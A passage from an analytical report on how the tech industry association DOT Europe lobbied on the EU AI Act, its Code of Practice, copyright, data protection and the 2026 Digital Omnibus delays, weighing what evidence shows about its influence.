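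The letter's example on biometrics was software that places digital objects over live pictures of people, as photo filters do. The adopted ban does not cover such software. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban targets systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or religious beliefs. A recital lists social media filters among the ancillary features that fall outside the definition of biometric categorisation. DOT Europe had preferred to treat the sensitive cases as high-risk rather than ban them, but the Act banned systems that infer the listed traits.

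Article 25 settled part of the dispute over the value chain. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must supply information and technical help unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This resembles the request in the joint call that developers be able to forbid such uses. Makers of general-purpose models must still document their models for the companies that build on them. The Act left other laws to govern liability for damage.

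The labelling rules make some of the distinctions DOT Europe asked for. Deepfakes and some texts that inform the public must carry visible labels, but text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty to add machine-readable marks is much broader. It covers text as well as images and has no general exception for tools that companies use internally, which DOT Europe had asked lawmakers to consider in the letter.

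On copyright, DOT Europe argued that web data changes constantly and that its volume made disclosure "impossible". That would be a good argument against having to list every work, but the Act requires only a summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the duty covers all general-purpose models, including open-source ones. The industry also gained from Article 53, which requires model makers to respect opt-outs under the text and data mining exception, the 2019 rule that allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder objects. This requirement supports the companies' view that the exception covers AI training, a view many rightsholders dispute.

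### The November statement and the deal

By November France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, Euractiv reported in *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). On 27 November DOT Europe and five other associations issued *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023). They still opposed classifying models by capability, but they now asked that, if it happened, any technical threshold reflect the scientific consensus and that industry and other experts help shape the obligations. They also asked for a formal way for model makers to pass information to the companies that use their models.

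Articles 53 and 56 contain versions of the last two ideas: a duty to inform those companies, and codes of practice drawn up with industry and other experts. The statement also objected that nobody had assessed the impact of the copyright duties. This was a reasonable complaint about procedure, since the Commission had made its assessment before Parliament added those duties.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. In a reaction dated the day before, DOT Europe said it was "disappointed by the significant departure from the original risk-based nature of the framework". El Ramly's statement repeated whole phrases from the October letter's passage on general-purpose models, which suggests that the association saw the rules on these models as its main defeat.

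### Meetings, documents and influence

DOT Europe appears in only one of the two investigations of lobbying on the AI Act that Corporate Europe Observatory published in 2023. For that report, published in February, Schyns counted 1,012 lobby meetings on AI that members of Parliament had recorded by mid-January 2023. DOT Europe had nine, tying for seventh with Bosch, Huawei and AlgorithmWatch. Google had 28, the consumer organisation BEUC 18 and Microsoft 14. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56 percent of the meetings.

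Nine meetings is a lot for such a small association, but the records do not show what anyone discussed. They are also incomplete, because only the members leading work on the law for their committee or political group had to report their meetings, and some did so only after the researchers contacted them. No one had to report meetings with assistants, who do much of the drafting.

Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report, *Byte by byte*, does not name DOT Europe. By its count, members of Parliament recorded 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to 12 October, 185 of them with industry and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society.

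The report also draws on position papers that companies sent to EU governments during the trilogue. The group obtained these papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Meta submitted a 134-page document that set its wording beside the texts of the three institutions. Like DOT Europe, Google and Microsoft wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted material. Microsoft wanted rules for the most capable models only, while Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. DOT Europe's letter, sent about a week later, was closer to Google's position, though its objection to a "multi-tier framework" did not rule out the single tier Microsoft wanted.

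Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the largest companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing much-needed requirements for foundation models. This was premature for general-purpose models, because the group published it before the final deal, which imposed binding duties on their makers. The conclusion is better supported for high-risk systems, where the self-assessment the group criticised became law. The papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted and of how closely they followed a closed negotiation.

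This evidence is not enough to credit DOT Europe with particular changes. Fifteen associations had signed the September call, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) raised the treatment of foundation models again in November. The American government had also sent suggested edits. Where DOT Europe got part of what it wanted, the negotiators were sometimes already moving that way. The Spanish presidency, for example, had already decided to reopen the discussion on biometric categorisation when DOT Europe welcomed the decision in its October letter. Snap, a DOT Europe member whose app is known for its photo filters, had also complained to the Commission about the high-risk classification of biometric categorisation. The exception for filters could have come from the presidency, Snap, DOT Europe or negotiators who saw no reason to ban them.

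## Lobbying on how the AI Act is applied: the Code of Practice, delays and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but a company cannot tell from its text alone what many of the duties require. Article 10, for example, obliges the provider of a high-risk system to manage its training data in a way that suits the system's purpose and to look for bias, but does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable. *Standardised bias?*, a study of the standards behind the Act, argues that lawmakers in effect outsourced such questions to Europe's standards bodies.

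The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission also interprets the Act in guidelines, and makers of general-purpose AI models can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. An association that lost an argument in the trilogue can raise it again while officials and experts write these documents. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the standards bodies as heavily skewed towards the technology industry.

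In 2024 DOT Europe listed the documents due under the Act and identified its members' priorities. It asked the Commission not to use guidelines or codes to add obligations that are not in the Act, and to balance disclosure against protecting trade secrets.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The drafting began in September 2024 under the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The experts wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each.

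The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's target date of 2 May. DOT Europe's annual report wrongly puts publication in June. The duties themselves applied from 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to the Commission's announcement, which the European Office of Cyprus reposted as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

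DOT Europe reports that it was an "active member" of the process and contributed until publication. It also met Kilian Gross, the AI Office official it describes as leading the drafting. In its report, DOT Europe does not identify any passage that changed as a result.

The code's stated purpose matches the association's main request. The code is meant to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025). CCIA still called the final code a disproportionate burden, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act. Article 53 of the Act already gave trade secrets some protection by making the documentation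 that authorities receive confidential.

The second draft of the Code separated systemic risks, which makers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce, from additional risks, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the second group. The experts did so in the third draft, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) replied that the Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks, even where other companies are legally required to deal with the same risks.

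The final code requires these providers to always assess four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on the list. Providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have a good deal of discretion over which ones they identify.

The code's copyright provisions became weaker in one area and stronger in another. Early drafts called for "copyright due diligence" on data sets that a provider obtains from others. The third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final code has no such measure. The third draft also asked only for reasonable efforts against output that infringes copyright, but under the final code signatories commit to proportionate technical safeguards and must prohibit infringing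 uses in their terms.

### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that model providers had far better access to the drafting than everyone else. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but only providers could attend dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. The other organisations attended large meetings where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions beforehand, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources told the two groups that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

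Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were possible. The European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about a "rushed procedure", and repeated its criticism in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

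Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. These stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but the workshops gave only the developers a direct exchange with the people writing the text. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. There was a practical case for the workshops, since the developers know how their models work and a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign, but the case for withholding the minutes is much weaker.

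The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the two groups' questions before the investigation was published. In June 2025, Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

The groups also objected to the consultancies that supported the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud. The think tank CEPS, another contractor, had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European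 Ombudsman.

The investigation does not mention DOT Europe. The association makes no AI models, so it probably had no seat in the provider workshops. But Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, all on its June 2024 membership list, were invited, and their own seats mattered more to them than one for the association would have.

### Copyright and AI training

DOT Europe adopted a position paper on AI and copyright in November 2024 and published it in January 2025. It argues that the text and data mining exception covers AI training, that developers need large data sets, and that lawmakers should not reopen the rule. In September 2025 DOT Europe drafted a response to a report by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who wanted stronger protection for rightsholders. It used the response in meetings with policymakers.

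The exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access, and opt-outs for online works must be machine-readable. Many authors reject this arrangement because it makes them responsible for opting out. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that developers had used authors' works without asking, and that authors now had to prove it. Her colleague Nina George wanted developers to disclose every title they had used, since authors otherwise cannot check whether developers respected their opt-outs.

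George's objection holds even if DOT Europe is right about the law. In 2023 the association had opposed any duty to disclose copyrighted training data, so it was defending a system of opt-outs while resisting disclosure that would help authors enforce them. Its argument also does not extend to pirated copies, because the exception does not cover them. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a database with 7.5 million pirated books.

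### Personal data: from "no revision" to amendments

A developer that collects text from the web also collects personal data, for which the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a legal basis. Asking millions of people for consent is hardly feasible, so developers rely on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to process data it needs for a lawful purpose unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own.

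In autumn 2024, when the European Data Protection Board was preparing an opinion on AI training, DOT Europe led a joint statement supported by 14 organisations. It sent the statement to the board and the press, and presented its own position at the board's workshop on 5 November. The board's opinion, issued that December, accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis but required companies to justify it case by case. DOT Europe says it played "an active role in shaping" the opinion, but its effect on the result is unclear.

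The same year, the association told the Commission that the GDPR worked well and did not need revision, and that guidance could deal with any shortcomings. In June 2025 it updated this position "to align with the Commission's simplification agenda", and in November it began drafting amendments on cookies, the definition of personal data, and legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Its report for 2025 still lists "Focus on enforcement, not reform" among its requests.

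DOT Europe's stated reasons were legal clarity and less duplication. For instance, it wanted to repeal the ePrivacy Directive because companies that use cookies have to follow both that law and the GDPR. On sensitive data it went further and objected to the GDPR's rules themselves, an objection that better enforcement would not resolve. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes a letter to the Danish government in which the association said that the GDPR's strict limits posed "challenges for AI development". It argued that models needed data on matters such as ethnicity and health to be accurate and fair.

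DOT Europe revised its position in June, before the Commission proposed its own amendments to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, so it was already following the Commission's political direction. The change is not unusual, since an association that would prefer no reform will still try to influence one that is under way.

Under the Commission's proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person it describes. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and send the records to a software firm. If the firm cannot link the codes to people, it could treat the records as outside the GDPR, even though the hospital can still identify everyone. The privacy groups noyb and EDRi objected that protection would then depend on who held the data.

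*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, reports that this new definition was rejected after a joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities. CERRE advises against changing the GDPR's basic concepts to promote innovation, a position closer to DOT Europe's 2024 view than to its 2025 amendments. Parliament was still working on the data protection part of the package in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

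### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people seek compensation for harm caused by AI. A claimant may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system that only its provider understands. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a provider's fault had caused the result.

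In its updated 2024 position, DOT Europe questioned whether the directive was necessary but suggested improvements in case lawmakers went ahead. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the directive an early casualty of the Commission's drive for deregulation. DOT Europe mentions the withdrawal in its report but does not claim credit for it.

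The doubt about necessity had some basis, since the new Product Liability Directive covers defective software, including AI. But that directive deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a job applicant whom a hiring system rejected because of her ethnicity.

### Later deadlines and the simplification study

DOT Europe asked the EU to extend the deadlines for high-risk systems to reflect "the actual availability of harmonised standards, guidance, and compliance tools". Others in the industry asked for much more. Meta wanted to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole Act. An unsigned paper in the German lobby register, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, called for a pause until at least August 2028 that would include the rules on general-purpose models and transparency. DIGITALEUROPE, whose position was closer to DOT Europe's,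 wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards appeared, and its *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that compliance was "not realistically possible" without those standards.

The standards were late. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Without standards, a small provider has to work out for itself what the Act means by adequate data or oversight, and may get it wrong.

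Delay also means that people who apply for jobs or loans wait longer for protection. If Corporate Europe Observatory is right about the industry's weight in the standards bodies, linking the deadline to the standards would give companies that want more time influence over when the deadline falls.

DOT Europe made its broader case in a study on simplifying the EU's digital rules, published in April 2025. DOT Europe says the Polish Council presidency, which ran until the end of June, took up several of the recommendations, but it names only one, a call for guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS, the EU's data protection board and supervisor, confirmed that the board and the Commission were preparing such guidelines. These would meet DOT Europe's request, but the overlap between the two laws was an obvious problem and the regulators had their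 own reasons to address it.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 if they were not. This was close to what DOT Europe had asked for. Parliament and the Council kept the final dates but dropped the condition that standards and support be ready. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the result a "fixed timeline". The rules will therefore apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

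Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
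| Enforcement against providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the Annex III areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

DOT Europe thus got later deadlines for high-risk systems, while those who wanted to pause the rules on general-purpose models failed. Providers that use the Annex III exemption must register the system in a public EU database. DOT Europe wanted to end this duty for those that gave "concrete justifications", and the Commission proposed deleting it, but lawmakers restored it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*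 (2026) reduces the information providers must submit but calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

The regulation also widens the permission to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Now providers and users of other AI systems and models may do it too, where strictly necessary and under the existing safeguards. This meets part of DOT Europe's argument about fairness, but it does not generally allow AI training on sensitive data.

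Lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. DOT Europe had campaigned with child rights groups in 2025 to make AI-generated child sexual abuse material a criminal offence.

### The article-by-article analysis

In January 2026, while Parliament and the Council were still considering the package, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an analysis of it. For each major change, they set the Commission's proposed wording beside quotations from the position papers of technology companies and their associations. They concluded that the proposals closely matched the industry's positions.

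Two passages quote DOT Europe. One quotes its letter to the Danish government beside the proposals on using personal data for AI training. The quoted lines only loosely match those proposals, because they describe a difficulty with sensitive data without proposing wording and do not mention legitimate interest, the subject of the main amendment. The section on delaying the AI Act quotes CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE and Meta.

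The passage on registration is a much better match. DOT Europe made the request in its response to the Commission's consultation, and the Commission then proposed almost exactly that. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for more, an end to both mandatory registration and the databases. But the Commission was looking for ways to cut administrative costs, and an official with that task could have chosen the same paragraph without reading either submission. Proving influence would require further evidence, such as internal drafts from before and after the consultation or a note that cites the association's paper.

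The analysis sometimes considers other explanations. On automated decisions, for example, it concludes that lobbying by insurers mattered more than that by technology companies. It is most useful as a record of who wanted which change, but it cannot show how much any one association contributed.

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited DOT Europe to comment. The Centre's *Dot Europe did not respond* records that the association did not reply about this analysis or about a later Corporate Europe Observatory report on social media. The Centre says Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond either. Not responding is not an admission, but it leaves the public without DOT Europe's own account of its part in the Omnibus.

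### The code on labelling AI content

In December 2025 DOT Europe gained a place in the drafting of another code, on the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. The association said work would begin in January 2026. In 2023 it had asked lawmakers to avoid broad labelling duties. Taking part in the drafting gave it a chance to influence how providers mark AI-generated images, sound and text, though the code could not remove the duties lawmakers had adopted.

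The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given them general validity across the EU. The codes also do not give companies a presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows one may still have to show that it complies with the Act.
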